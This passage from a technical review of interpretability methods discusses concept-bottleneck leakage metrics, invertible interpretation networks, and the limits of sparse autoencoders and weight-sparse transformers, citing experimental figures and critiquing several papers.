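The 33-pixel model's 43% is close to the 37.5% that the workers' labels support, but the model may not be using the same information. Each of its scores comes from a single patch, so the researchers could check where that patch was. When the model was trained on species labels, the patch lay near the correct body part for 80% of head concepts, 18% of body concepts and 1% of tail concepts. The head is the best clue to the species, and species labels make it possible to predict every concept from the head. Training on labels for each photograph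 instead changed these figures to 59%, 46% and 8%.

Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the body part that a concept describes and measured the change in the concept's score. In the 33-pixel model, where scores run from −1 to 1, blurring the described part lowered the score by 0.44 on average, compared with about 0.08 for a random area and 0.28 for an unrelated body part. The scores responded to local evidence, but often to the wrong part of the bird.

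The embedding model's scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.034 when the relevant part of the image was blurred, compared with 0.031 for an unrelated part and 0.017 for a random area. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and someone reading the scores could not tell why. The researchers expect such scores to mislead people who try to correct them, but they did not test corrections, and all their results come from one dataset.

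### The Sidechannel Independence Score

For models with an explicit side channel, Debot and Marra turn their test of switching it off into a score. They compare a model's ordinary predictions (default mode) with those it makes when the side channel has the same value for every input, such as its average over the training data (bottleneck mode). If y_i and ȳ_i are the two predictions for example i, the Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share that agree:

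$$\text{SIS}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[\,y_i=\bar y_i\,]$$

A score of 100% means that the side channel never changes an answer. The score of a model that ignores its concepts entirely depends on the task. On a balanced yes-or-no question, such a model gives one constant answer in bottleneck mode and still scores 50%. The score also counts only changed answers, so it misses a side channel that raises the model's confidence from 55% to 95%. It can't detect leakage within the concepts either, so Debot and Marra round concept scores to yes or no, though on CUB rounding would leave most of the species information in place.

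They prefer their score to an earlier completeness score from Havasi and colleagues, which estimates how much of the information about the answer the concepts contain. If the concepts determine the answer but a linear final layer puts all its weight on one unlabelled unit, the completeness score is still 1, even though nobody can see how the concepts led to the answer.

Because SIS counts agreements, a tiny change to the weights usually leaves it unchanged, which makes it unsuitable as a training goal. Debot and Marra instead penalise the distance between the two modes' probabilities. Training maximises

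$$\log p(y\,|\,x)+\alpha\log p(c\,|\,x)-\beta\,D\big(p(y\,|\,x),\,\bar p(y\,|\,x)\big)$$

where p̄ is the prediction in bottleneck mode and D is a measure of distance between distributions. If the model gives "young" a probability of 0.9 in default mode and 0.6 in bottleneck mode, the total variation distance is 0.3. The model can reduce the penalty by relying less on the side channel or by making better use of its concepts.

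On MNIST-Addition, the penalty worked well for models whose final step is a neural network. Models with a linear final step were either accurate but wholly dependent on the side channel, or independent of it but very inaccurate. A model that applies learned logic rules also failed at first, but became nearly perfect in both accuracy and independence once Debot and Marra supplied rules from a decision tree.

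On CelebA, where concepts are missing, the weight β controls the trade-off between accuracy and independence. The linear model for age loses 0.19 points when the most accurate versions with and without the penalty are compared, so a stronger penalty could reduce accuracy further. Randomly switching off the side channel during training, an existing alternative, raised the score less than the penalty did. The penalty also made models respond more to corrected concepts.

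One figure in the paper needs correcting. For a score of 60% measured on 1,000 examples, Debot and Marra give a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%, based on Hoeffding's inequality. That inequality says that the chance of an error of ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this to 0.05 gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2\times 1000}}\approx 0.043$$

The interval should therefore be 55.7% to 64.3%. A margin of two points would require about 4,600 examples. The usual normal approximation gives a margin of about three points for 1,000 examples, so it does not support the printed interval either.

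### The Clarity score

A model without a side channel can still use the wrong concepts. To penalise this, Panousis and Marcos combine three quantities. Sparsity S is the share of concepts that are inactive for an image, precision P is the share of active concepts that the image's labels mark as present, and A is task accuracy. Clarity is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{Clarity}=\frac{3}{\frac1S+\frac1P+\frac1A}$$

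Panousis and Marcos object to scores in which a high result on one measure can offset a low result on another. If every concept a model shows is wrong, its precision is zero. With 98% sparsity and 95% accuracy, its ordinary average would still be 64%, but its Clarity would be zero. The table gives both averages for two of their CUB models built on a larger version of CLIP. One takes its concept scores directly from CLIP, and the other takes them from a predictor trained on attribute labels.

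| Concept scores from | Accuracy | Sparsity | Precision | Ordinary average | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 83.2% | 83.7% | 15.3% | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Trained predictor | 77.5% | 96.6% | 53.8% | 0.76 | 0.72 |

On SUN, a dataset of scenes, the most accurate model reached 65.1% accuracy with a precision of about 10%, while the model with the highest Clarity reached 56.4% accuracy with a precision of 35%. Ordinary concept accuracy can hide such differences in precision. Two CUB models had concept accuracies of 87.2% and 90.1%, but their precision was 20% and 53%, respectively.

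Panousis and Marcos also argue that a Pareto frontier can make a model with meaningless concepts look competitive. This is true of a plot of accuracy against sparsity, but adding precision as a third axis would expose the problem and, unlike a single number, show which goal the model had failed to meet. Sparsity is also an imperfect measure, because adding thousands of concepts that a model never uses raises it without shortening the list that a person has to read. Errors in CUB's labels affect precision, and a concept can be marked correct for an image even when its score came from the bird's head.

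### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a good concept model can have some leakage, although these audits could suggest otherwise. Real concept sets are usually incomplete, and a model meant to recognise reptiles without the concept "scales" will do badly unless other information reaches its final layer. If the only alternative to leakage is a much less accurate model, he argues, people will not use concept models.

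He calls leakage benign under two conditions. First, the extra part of the code must supply the information about the answer that the concepts lack. Second, everything a concept contributes to the answer must be in the part of the code that a person overwrites when correcting that concept. In the beak example, the extra detail that separates A from B would move to another variable, so setting the beak score to 1 would no longer turn B into A. The final layer must also learn to use the code this way, which the code alone can't guarantee.

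To encourage it, he adds the task loss that the model would incur if every concept were set to its true value:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{int}}=\mathbb E\Big[\mathcal L_Y\big(f(g(x\,|\,c\text{ set to its true value})),\,y\big)\Big]$$

This directly promotes the first condition. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that the second tends to follow because networks tend to learn simple solutions. If a concept's true value always appears in a known place, reading it there is easier than storing it again elsewhere. He has some experimental support for this. In one test, he trained a network without a concept-prediction loss, but set 22 of its internal units to true concept values when computing the extra loss. The network learned to respond to corrections, and its own values for those units partly matched the concepts.

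The main comparison uses a version of CUB with only 22 concepts. A model with 500 additional unlabelled units reached 73.3% accuracy, against 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck model, and predicted the concepts about equally well. It also benefited from corrections, whereas some leaky models trained without the extra loss barely responded to them.

Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest final-layer weights for each species in the leaky model and the bottleneck model. On average, 4.3 of the five were on the same concepts in both, about as many as between two training runs of the bottleneck model. He concludes that the two models use concepts in much the same way. But 500 units with small weights can together outweigh five with large ones, so this comparison does not show how often the concepts determine the answer.

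SIS would measure that more directly. If the 22 predicted concepts support no more than about 47.6% accuracy, holding the unlabelled units fixed would have to change at least 26% of the leaky model's answers. Debot and Marra point out more generally that a model can respond well to corrections even when much of the information it uses is in the side channel. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain the task either, and that a partial explanation is still useful.

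### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The two sides partly agree. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be benign, and ask researchers to identify where extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can make a model unresponsive to corrections. It is still unclear whether a model trained as he proposes uses outside information only where the concepts are insufficient.

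A task with a complete set of concepts, such as MNIST-Addition, would test whether training can limit leakage to information the concepts lack. Debot and Marra found that models relied on side channels they did not need on this task, so missing concepts can't explain all leakage. If the extra loss raised SIS to nearly 100% there without reducing accuracy, that would be evidence that training can limit leakage in this way. A low SIS would mean that the model still bypasses concepts that are sufficient for the task.

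Corrections also need a harder test, since the simulated ones on CUB usually reveal part of the answer, which is the bird's species. A fairer experiment would base corrections on what a person sees in each photograph, including photographs of birds that look unlike the rest of their species, and would also test unfamiliar kinds of image. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) studied corrections on such images, and Espinosa Zarlenga cites it for the concern that leakage may severely weaken those corrections. If leaky models kept their advantage in both settings, the case for removing leakage would be much weaker.

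Blurring tests would show whether the concept scores also work as explanations. Training for the embedding model in the CUB audit included supplying it with true concepts, which Espinosa Zarlenga regards as an approximate form of his extra loss. Its scores still hardly changed when the relevant body part disappeared from the image. If models trained with the full loss behave the same way, they may be useful when an expert can correct their concepts, but their scores would be poor evidence of what they detected in the image.

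## Experiments that interpret an already trained model

The methods described so far mostly change how a network learns, which can reduce its accuracy. Other methods leave a trained network unchanged and translate its internal numbers into readable ones, so the network's own accuracy cannot fall. But the translation may cover only part of what the network computes, and it may include concepts that the network never uses.

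### The interpretable lens

Adel and colleagues start with a code z from a trained VAE and side information s for some of the images, such as the digit and its stroke thickness. Their interpretable lens variable model (ILVM) converts z into a new code z*, whose variables predict each attribute through a weighted sum. They define "interpretable" as having a simple relationship, here linear, to something people understand.

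A weighted sum of the original variables often can't predict an attribute, because a VAE has no reason to store it in a straight line. ILVM therefore bends the code with a normalizing flow, a chain of invertible steps. Adel and colleagues use planar flows, in which each step has the form

$$f(z)=z+u\,h(w^{\top}z+b)$$

Training sets the vectors u and w and the number b, while h is a fixed nonlinear function such as tanh. The step moves each code along u by an amount that depends only on the code's position along w.

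Suppose a code has two variables, z₁ and z₂, and z₂ equals t − tanh(z₁), where t is stroke thickness. No weighted sum of z₁ and z₂ equals t. A planar step with w = (1, 0), u = (0, 1) and b = 0 adds tanh(z₁) to the second variable, which then equals t. Subtracting tanh(z₁) undoes the step, so the new code contains the same information as the old one. Real codes need a chain of several steps, since each step shifts the code along only one direction.

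To train the lens, Adel and colleagues treat z* as the hidden cause of both z and s, and maximise a lower bound much like the ELBO:

$$\log p(z,s)\ge \mathbb{E}_{q(z^*|z,s)}\big[\log p(z^*)+\log p(z|z^*)+\log p(s|z^*)-\log q(z^*|z,s)\big]$$

The term log p(z|z*) is high when the new code determines the old one, and log p(s|z*) is high when the attributes follow linearly from the new code. The other two terms keep z* close to its prior. Evaluating q requires computing how much each flow step stretches or compresses the space around a code, which is easy for planar steps.

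Most images have no side information. For these, the model treats s as a second hidden variable and guesses it together with z*:

$$\log p(z)\ge \mathbb{E}_{q(s,z^*|z)}\big[\log p(z^*)+\log p(z|z^*)+\log p(s|z^*)-\log q(s,z^*|z)\big]$$

The unlabelled images help the lens learn how z and z* are related, and the labelled ones determine what the variables in z* mean.

### Choosing which images to label

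Because labels define what counts as interpretable, Adel and colleagues let the model choose which image a person should label next. It picks the image j whose attribute would share the most information with the new code:

$$\hat\jmath=\arg\max_j\; H(s_j)-\mathbb{E}_{z^*}\big[H(s_j|z^*)\big]$$

Suppose the attribute is "thick stroke" and the model gives two images an overall probability of 50%. For the first image, every plausible value of z* also gives 50%. The entropy is 1 bit both before and after fixing z*, so the difference is zero. The stroke may be of medium thickness, and a label would add little information. For the second image, half of the plausible values give 95% and the other half give 5%. Fixing z* lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.29 bits, a difference of 0.71 bits, and a label would show which half of the values is right.

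A rule that picks the image with the highest overall entropy would rank these two images equally. Adel and colleagues compared their rule with that one and with random selection on MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), adding 50 labels at a time. They report the results only as curves and don't state how many labels their rule saves.

### The joint model and the scores

Adel and colleagues also built a jointly learnt variable model (JLVM), which learns z* directly from the image x. It combines an ordinary VAE objective with an information bottleneck that keeps information about s and discards the rest of x. For each image, the reconstruction and compression parts of its objective are

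$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z^*|x)}\big[\log p(x|z^*)\big]-D_{KL}\big(q(z^*|x)\,\|\,p(z^*)\big)-\beta D_{KL}\big(p(z^*|x)\,\|\,q(z^*)\big)$$

and a further term rewards codes from which s is easy to predict. The second KL divergence comes from the bottleneck. It has the same form as a regularisation penalty, which is why Adel and colleagues describe compression and regularisation as closely aligned. JLVM can use details of the image that the VAE's code omits, but its objective trades reconstruction against interpretability.

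Adel and colleagues compared the models using the score they had proposed for labelled test images. For each attribute, they selected the variable in z* that carries the most information about it. A linear support vector machine, with its outputs converted to probabilities, then predicted the attribute from that variable alone. The score is the sum of the log probabilities given to the correct values. This sum can never be positive, yet they report the score as a percentage without explaining the conversion.

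The table gives their scores and, from the supplement, the average log-likelihood of test images (higher is better). The third dataset contains rendered chairs.

| | MNIST | SVHN | Chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILVM score | 95.2% | 85.7% | 87.4% |
| JLVM score | 89.8% | 90.1% | 89.8% |
| InfoGAN score | 83.3% | 83.9% | 85.2% |
| ILVM log-likelihood | −110.4 | −189.5 | −177 |
| JLVM log-likelihood | −111.1 | −194.8 | −183.2 |

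On MNIST, ILVM scored higher than JLVM on both interpretability and log-likelihood. On the other two datasets, JLVM scored 4.4 and 2.4 points higher for interpretability, but its log-likelihood was 5.3 and 6.2 lower. A lens cannot recover an attribute that is missing from the code, and Adel and colleagues suggest that joint training helps when a dataset has too few variations of each object for the VAE to learn a representative code.

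InfoGAN's lower scores provide little evidence about the lens itself, because ILVM and JLVM were trained on the scored attributes, towards the same kind of linear relationship that the score measures, while InfoGAN had no attribute labels. The VAE's original code z would be a more useful baseline, but the table omits it. The score also doesn't penalise a variable for encoding a second attribute, a weakness it shares with MIG.

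### "No loss in accuracy"

Adel and colleagues claim that the lens gives an interpretable representation "with no loss in accuracy". This is true of the original model, because the lens doesn't change it. It is less clear that z* can replace z. The paper describes the flow in two ways. In one formula, it acts on z itself, so running it backwards returns z exactly. In the bound, it acts on a random starting value whose distribution depends on z, and the model has to predict z from z*. Under the second description, the result of editing z* and then decoding it would depend on how good that prediction is. The supplement gives log-likelihoods for ILVM and JLVM but not for the original VAE, so it doesn't test the claim.

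An invertible map used to interpret a trained model may also create structure that the model doesn't use. Suppose a classifier's hidden layer holds two yes-or-no values, a and b, and its answer depends only on b. The map can keep a and replace b with a value that records whether exactly one of a and b is true. This loses no information, and the new attribute can be read directly from the map's output, although no part of the classifier computes it.

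Editing the new code does not fully establish which attribute the classifier uses. If someone flips the new attribute, keeps a fixed and maps the result back, b flips and so does the answer. The classifier would then appear to use the exclusive-or. They could work out that b alone matters only by noticing that the effect reverses whenever a changes.

There is very little evidence on how ILVM performs on classifiers. Adel and colleagues applied the lens to a hidden layer of a network trained on rotated digits, with orientation as the side information. They show three images, two of them at similar angles. The hidden activations for those two look unrelated before the lens is applied and similar afterward. They call this result preliminary, and they did not test whether the network's predictions depend on the orientation variable.

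### Invertible interpretation networks

Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, tested classifiers more directly. They split a trained network into an encoder E, which ends at a hidden layer, and a remainder G, which produces the output. An invertible network T then maps the hidden layer's activations z to groups of variables, one for each concept and a residual group for everything else. Since T has an exact inverse, G(T⁻¹(T(z))) equals G(z), so applying T and then its inverse doesn't change the output, apart from rounding errors.

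T is trained on pairs of images that share a concept, such as two animals of the same species. In the shared concept's group, the second image's variables should be close to σ times the first image's, where σ is a correlation between 0 and 1. The other groups should be unrelated across the pair. With σ = 0.9, the variance of the shared group's values around this prediction is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, compared with 1 for an unrelated group. Training adjusts T to make the observed pairs as probable as possible under these assumptions.

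Finding such pairs can take a lot of work. Esser and colleagues show that a user can instead create pairs that define "roundness" by drawing one round and one angular sketch, then using a style-transfer program to redraw the training images in both styles.

One experiment applied the translation T to the 64 activations just before the output of a classifier for randomly coloured digits, which was about 97% accurate. It then varied one group of variables at a time, translated the result back into activations and recorded the classifier's prediction. Varying the digit group changed the predicted digit, but varying the colour group mostly did not, so the paper concludes that the classifier is nearly invariant to colour. A similar test on a ResNet-50 trained on animal faces found that its predictions depended on roundness but not on greyness.

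The method also estimates how many variables each concept needs. For an autoencoder, which must reproduce the colour, it assigned 12 variables to the digit and 19 to the colour. For the classifier, it assigned 22 to the digit and 11 to the colour. The classifier therefore still carries some information about colour, even though its answers barely depend on it. A reader who saw only the translated code might have assumed that colour affected the classifier's answers.

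Esser and colleagues do not compare accuracy before and after translation, but the comparison is unnecessary because the translation is exactly invertible. The drawback is that 31 of the classifier's 64 variables remain unexplained in the residual group, after 22 and 11 are assigned to named concepts. The paper's claim that modifying the architecture always trades off interpretability against performance is too strong, because concept bottlenecks matched unrestricted networks on knee X-rays.

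Without any pairs, T can still make the translated variables independent and normally distributed. This turned ordinary autoencoders into good image generators. On CelebA, the FID was 20.2, compared with 44.4 for a two-stage VAE and 30.3 for the best GAN tested. Part of that gain may come from the autoencoder's training loss, which included a learned measure of image similarity. As with VAEs, independence alone does not make the variables interpretable. The researchers found a direction for each attribute afterwards, using images with and without it. Moving along the "beard" direction sometimes also changed a person's apparent gender, because the two are strongly correlated in the photographs.

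### Post-hoc concept bottlenecks

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou introduced the post-hoc concept bottleneck model in 2022. It replaces the last layer of a trained classifier with a layer that scores concepts and a sparse linear layer that predicts the class from those scores. For each concept, researchers collect images with and without it and find the direction in the hidden layer that best separates the two sets. An image's score for that concept is the position of its activations along that direction.

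Accuracy can fall here because the new layer receives only the components of the activations that lie along the concept directions. With 2,048 activations and 170 concepts, this discards at least 1,878 independent directions. The label-free models of Oikarinen and colleagues, which also build on an existing image network, were up to five percentage points less accurate than the original networks.

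Adding a residual predictor can recover much of the lost accuracy. It takes the original activations as input and is trained to correct the concept layer's mistakes. Fitting it after the concept layer leaves the concept weights unchanged, but it needs the same checks as any other side channel.

### Sparse autoencoders

All these methods need someone to name the concepts or supply examples. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), mainly on large language models, to look for concepts without using labels. The usual motivation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has activations by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few at a time. Each activation would then respond to many unrelated concepts.

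An SAE takes the activations x at one layer and computes a much longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero. It then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of learned directions, called the dictionary:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x+b_{enc}),\qquad \hat x=Dz+b_{dec}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is one feature's direction. Training minimises

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

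so the weight λ sets how much reconstruction error one accepts for a shorter list of active features. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe two common problems with this loss.

First, the sparsity penalty shrinks feature strengths. Suppose a feature's direction has length 1, its correct strength is a, and no other feature is active. If the SAE assigns it strength z, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2, or at 0 if that value is negative. With λ = 0.4, a feature of true strength 1 is assigned 0.8, and one of strength 0.15 is assigned 0. The penalty adds reconstruction error even when the SAE has found the right feature.

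The second problem is dead features. If a feature's input to the ReLU is negative for every x, small changes to its weights don't affect the loss, so it stops learning. Chaudhry and colleagues ran a synthetic test in which the dictionary directions were very similar. Over 95% of the features in one common type of SAE died at typical sparsity levels. Their alternative penalty reduced this to about 41%.

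TopK sparse autoencoders, a common type, drop the sparsity penalty and keep only the k strongest features for each input, which avoids shrinking the feature activations. BatchTopK limits the total number of active features across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns an activation threshold for each feature.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) compares the penalty with TopK on a toy network that compresses 32 artificial features into eight activations and represents 22 of those features well. Because Bal knew the true directions, he could count how many of the 22 each SAE found. The table gives averages over three seeds.

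| Method | Active features | Reconstruction loss | True features found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, λ = 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| TopK, k = 6 | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |

TopK with k = 4 beat the penalty with λ = 0.1 on both reconstruction and recovery. Among the TopK models, however, better reconstruction went with worse recovery. Eight suitable directions are enough to rebuild any point in eight dimensions, so an SAE that can use 13 features for each point can reconstruct well without finding the right ones. In a real language model, nobody knows the right number of features to allow.

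### Putting the rewritten activations back

Reading an SAE's features does not change the language model's accuracy. To test whether the features capture the information the model uses, researchers replace the activation x with the SAE's reconstruction x̂ and run the remaining layers. Any rise in the model's prediction error is the accuracy lost by relying on the features alone.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are often scored by comparing the increase in the model's loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations with the increase when the activations are set to zero. Suppose the model's average loss is 2.5 nats per token normally, 12.5 with zeros and 2.7 with the reconstruction. The SAE has then recovered 9.8 of the 10 nats, or 98%. This percentage looks high because deleting a whole layer's activations is so destructive. The remaining 0.2-nat increase still lowers the probability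 the model assigns to the correct next token by 18% on (geometric) average.

One can avoid this cost when editing a feature. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, describe edits that keep the reconstruction error in place:

$$x'=x+D(z'-z)$$

If nobody changes a feature, z' equals z and the model behaves exactly as before. The error x − x̂ has the same role as the residual group in an invertible interpretation network. It preserves accuracy but may contain part of what the model computes, in a form nobody can read.

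### How much of the activation remains unexplained

The standard measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance of the activations. It can look excellent for the wrong reason. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) separates the variance into one dominant direction, with share w₁ of the total, and the remaining "content":

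$$\mathrm{FVU}_{total}=w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{1}+(1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{content}$$

For the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the content variance unexplained, so content must make up only about 0.1% of the total. An SAE can therefore explain nearly all the variance by reproducing a single direction that may carry little information about any particular text.

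Across the models tested, SAEs with 64 active features left between 12% and 33% of the content unexplained. This was less than principal component analysis left with 64 components, even when the components could vary from input to input. Letting the dominant direction bypass the SAE cut the content error by 33.9% for Qwen, but by less than 5% for the other models.

The error is also large in image generators. *SharedSAE* (2026) trains one dictionary for four blocks of a diffusion model and for every stage of noise removal. On 500 new prompts, it left 40.0% of the variance unexplained (FVU 0.400), compared with 49.2% for separate SAEs of the same width. Both results come from a different kind of network than the Qwen figures and use a different normalisation.

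### Random baselines

Low reconstruction error does not show that an SAE found the model's own features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four types of SAE the correct feature count and sparsity.

When all features were equally common, three of the four types of sparse autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions. One of them, BatchTopK, found three of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%, so it was possible to recover the directions. When some features were much rarer than others, as they are in real text, every type explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the directions and the others found between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

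Korznikov and colleagues then used real activations from the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, where the true features are unknown. They trained three baseline versions of the SAE. One kept its dictionary directions fixed at random values, one did the same with its encoder directions, and a "soft-frozen" version let each dictionary direction move only a limited distance from its random start.

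The table compares these baselines with fully trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. For the interpretability score, a language model describes a feature from examples and uses the description to predict when the feature will be active. Probing tests whether a few features can predict a known concept. Editing tests whether changing features alters one fact while leaving others unchanged.

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
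|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A feature can therefore have a good description even if much of its direction is due to chance. However, the soft-frozen baseline is less random than its name suggests. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which fixes 64% of their squared length and leaves 36% free. A direction that starts out unrelated to a real feature could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. The results support Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that these four measures cannot validate an SAE, but they do not show that trained SAEs have learned nothing.

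Another control randomizes the language model itself. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on untrained networks and, in several settings, found interpretability scores similar to those for trained networks. Some of what looks like learned structure may therefore come from the text or the architecture.

### Simple alternatives and causal tests

SAEs also need to be compared with methods that use the activations directly. Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey discusses a test of controlling which language a model writes in. One method subtracted the average activations for one group of texts from those for another, added the difference to the model's activations, and scored 84.5. The same procedure using SAE features scored 42.3, but the two methods acted on different layers, so the features may not account for the whole gap. For classification, the survey describes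 studies in which SAE features seemed to beat ordinary activations, and another in which much of the advantage disappeared when they were compared with a stronger baseline that used ordinary activations.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) studied why SAEs fail on unfamiliar combinations of concepts. The artificial training data might pair concept 1 with 2 and concept 2 with 3, while the test data paired 1 with 3. SAEs recovered the concepts poorly on such new pairs. Replacing the encoder with a slower method that searches for the best sparse code for each input did not fix this when the method used the SAE's dictionary. The same search was almost perfect with the true dictionary, which suggests that the failure came mostly from the directions in the SAE's dictionary.

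Barin-Pacela and colleagues report that a version of the search that learned its own dictionary also beat TopK SAEs on real activations, across all eight probing datasets for Gemma-2-2B. On the smaller Pythia-70M, it was the only unsupervised method to beat a classifier trained on the raw activations. But neither it nor the SAEs learned good dictionaries when the number of artificial concepts grew large, so learning a good dictionary remains a problem at the scale of real models.

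Bal tested whether features that match a true direction also respond to it. In a badly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features were never active when the true feature was present, compared with two of the 22 in a well-trained one. In good SAEs, this happens because the toy network sometimes stores two features in opposite directions as a shortcut. A dictionary direction for the first feature then also exactly matches the second, apart from its sign. Because feature strengths cannot be negative, the SAE responds only to the first. Someone monitoring the second feature would see nothing, although they could still steer the network by pushing along the same direction.

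Bal checked a published SAE for GPT-2 and found matches for only seven of 83 concepts, and one of the seven was inactive in this way. The sample is small and comes from a single author, but it suggests that the problem also occurs outside toy networks.

Successful steering can also mislead researchers about how a model normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and colleagues in which the edited direction has two parts. One part varies with the concept but has no effect on the output, and the other affects the output but is normally inactive. The edit sends the concept's signal through the inactive part, which changes the answer by a route the model did not use before. As with the exclusive-or map, researchers can control a model through a readable variable that does not control its output in ordinary computation.

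### Repeated runs

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data with different seeds and found substantially different features. This is evidence against treating SAE features as the model's own units, which retraining should recover. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work by Gerasimov and colleagues partly explains the difference. In that work, the features that vary between seeds contribute little to reconstruction, and groups of them span similar spaces in each run. This resembles the rotation problem for VAEs, in that two runs may find the same plane, for example, but different axes within it.

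Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on different amounts of data and matched the features of each one to one with those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features matched closely after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. When the model ran on the SAE's reconstructed activations, its predictions were already close to those it made with the reference SAE after 5 million tokens, and nearly the same after 25 or 50 million. If training stopped when reconstruction levelled off, more data would still replace most of the features.

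Selecting activations that differed as much as possible from one another gave higher interpretability scores than random selection in 79% of comparisons, but random selection gave better reconstruction.

### Separating concepts in a diffusion model

SAE training does not require concepts to have separate features, and adding that requirement brings back the joint objective. In *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop an image generator from drawing one concept, such as dogs in a cartoon style, without affecting flowers in the same style. An ordinary SAE often uses the same features for both. Their method, SAEParate, adds a layer to the encoder and a loss that pulls together the codes of images with the same concept label and pushes the others apart.

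The table compares the two after 20,000 training steps each. Cluster rate measures how reliably a code is closest to its own concept's centre, and centre similarity measures how alike these centres are. CLIPScore measures how well the generated images match their prompts.

| | Ordinary SAE | SAEParate |
|---|---|---|
| Variance unexplained | 0.172 | 0.217 |
| Cluster rate | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Centre similarity | 0.73 | 0.06 |
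| CLIPScore | 29.158 | 29.323 |

Separating the concepts raised the unexplained variance by about a quarter. The extra encoder layer should, if anything, have improved reconstruction, so the separation loss alone may raise the unexplained variance by more than that. Kim and colleagues take the similar CLIPScores as a sign that image quality did not clearly suffer. But an image can lose fine detail and still match its prompt, so the missing detail would hardly change its CLIPScore.

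The trade-off was worthwhile for the intended purpose. On the full benchmark, SAEParate removed the target object in 95.2% of cases, compared with 77.4% for the ordinary SAE, while both measures of how well other concepts were preserved changed by less than one percentage point. In a harder test, Kim and colleagues removed golden retrievers while trying to keep 13 other dog breeds. SAEParate preserved the other breeds in 77.2% of cases, compared with 33.1% for the ordinary SAE.

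The advantage was less clear on a newer image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium Turbo. A simplified version of SAEParate raised the rate of successful removal from 43.3% to 71.7%, but accuracy on the objects it should have kept fell from 70.8% to 60.3%. The absolute figures are uncertain because the classifiers that judged these images were trained on a different kind of image.

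## Experiments that train language models and image generators to be interpretable

Sparse autoencoders describe a network after training and leave unexplained whatever they fail to reconstruct. Other methods constrain the network while it learns, so any loss of accuracy affects the model that people will use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the mechanisms inside neural networks, groups several of these methods under "interpretability-by-design". One makes most of a language model's weights zero. Another makes the last step before the output a sum of named concepts.

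### Weight-sparse transformers

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Attention layers copy information from one token's list to another's. Between attention layers, MLP layers update each list separately, using units called neurons. In an ordinary, or "dense", transformer with 2,048 numbers per token, each neuron reads from and writes to all of them, which gives it 4,096 connections, too many for anyone to describe what they do together.

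Researchers at the AI company OpenAI cut most of these connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and repeated three operations at each step:

1. Update every weight in the usual way.
2. In each weight matrix, keep a fixed fraction of the weights, those furthest from zero, and set the rest to zero.
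3. During the first half of training, shrink that fraction gradually from all the weights to the target.

The updates also apply to weights that are currently zero, so a weight can become nonzero again if its next update makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, which would leave the neuron above with about four connections. The models also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at most points in the network. Gao and colleagues left one part dense because its meaning is already plain. This part is a table that adjusts the prediction according to the last token alone.

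Sparse autoencoders limit how many features are active at once, but not how those features affect one another. Limiting the number of nonzero weights in a network restricts how its neurons affect one another. It also discourages spreading one concept over many neurons, because each extra neuron needs connections that count toward the limit.

### Pruning a model down to one task

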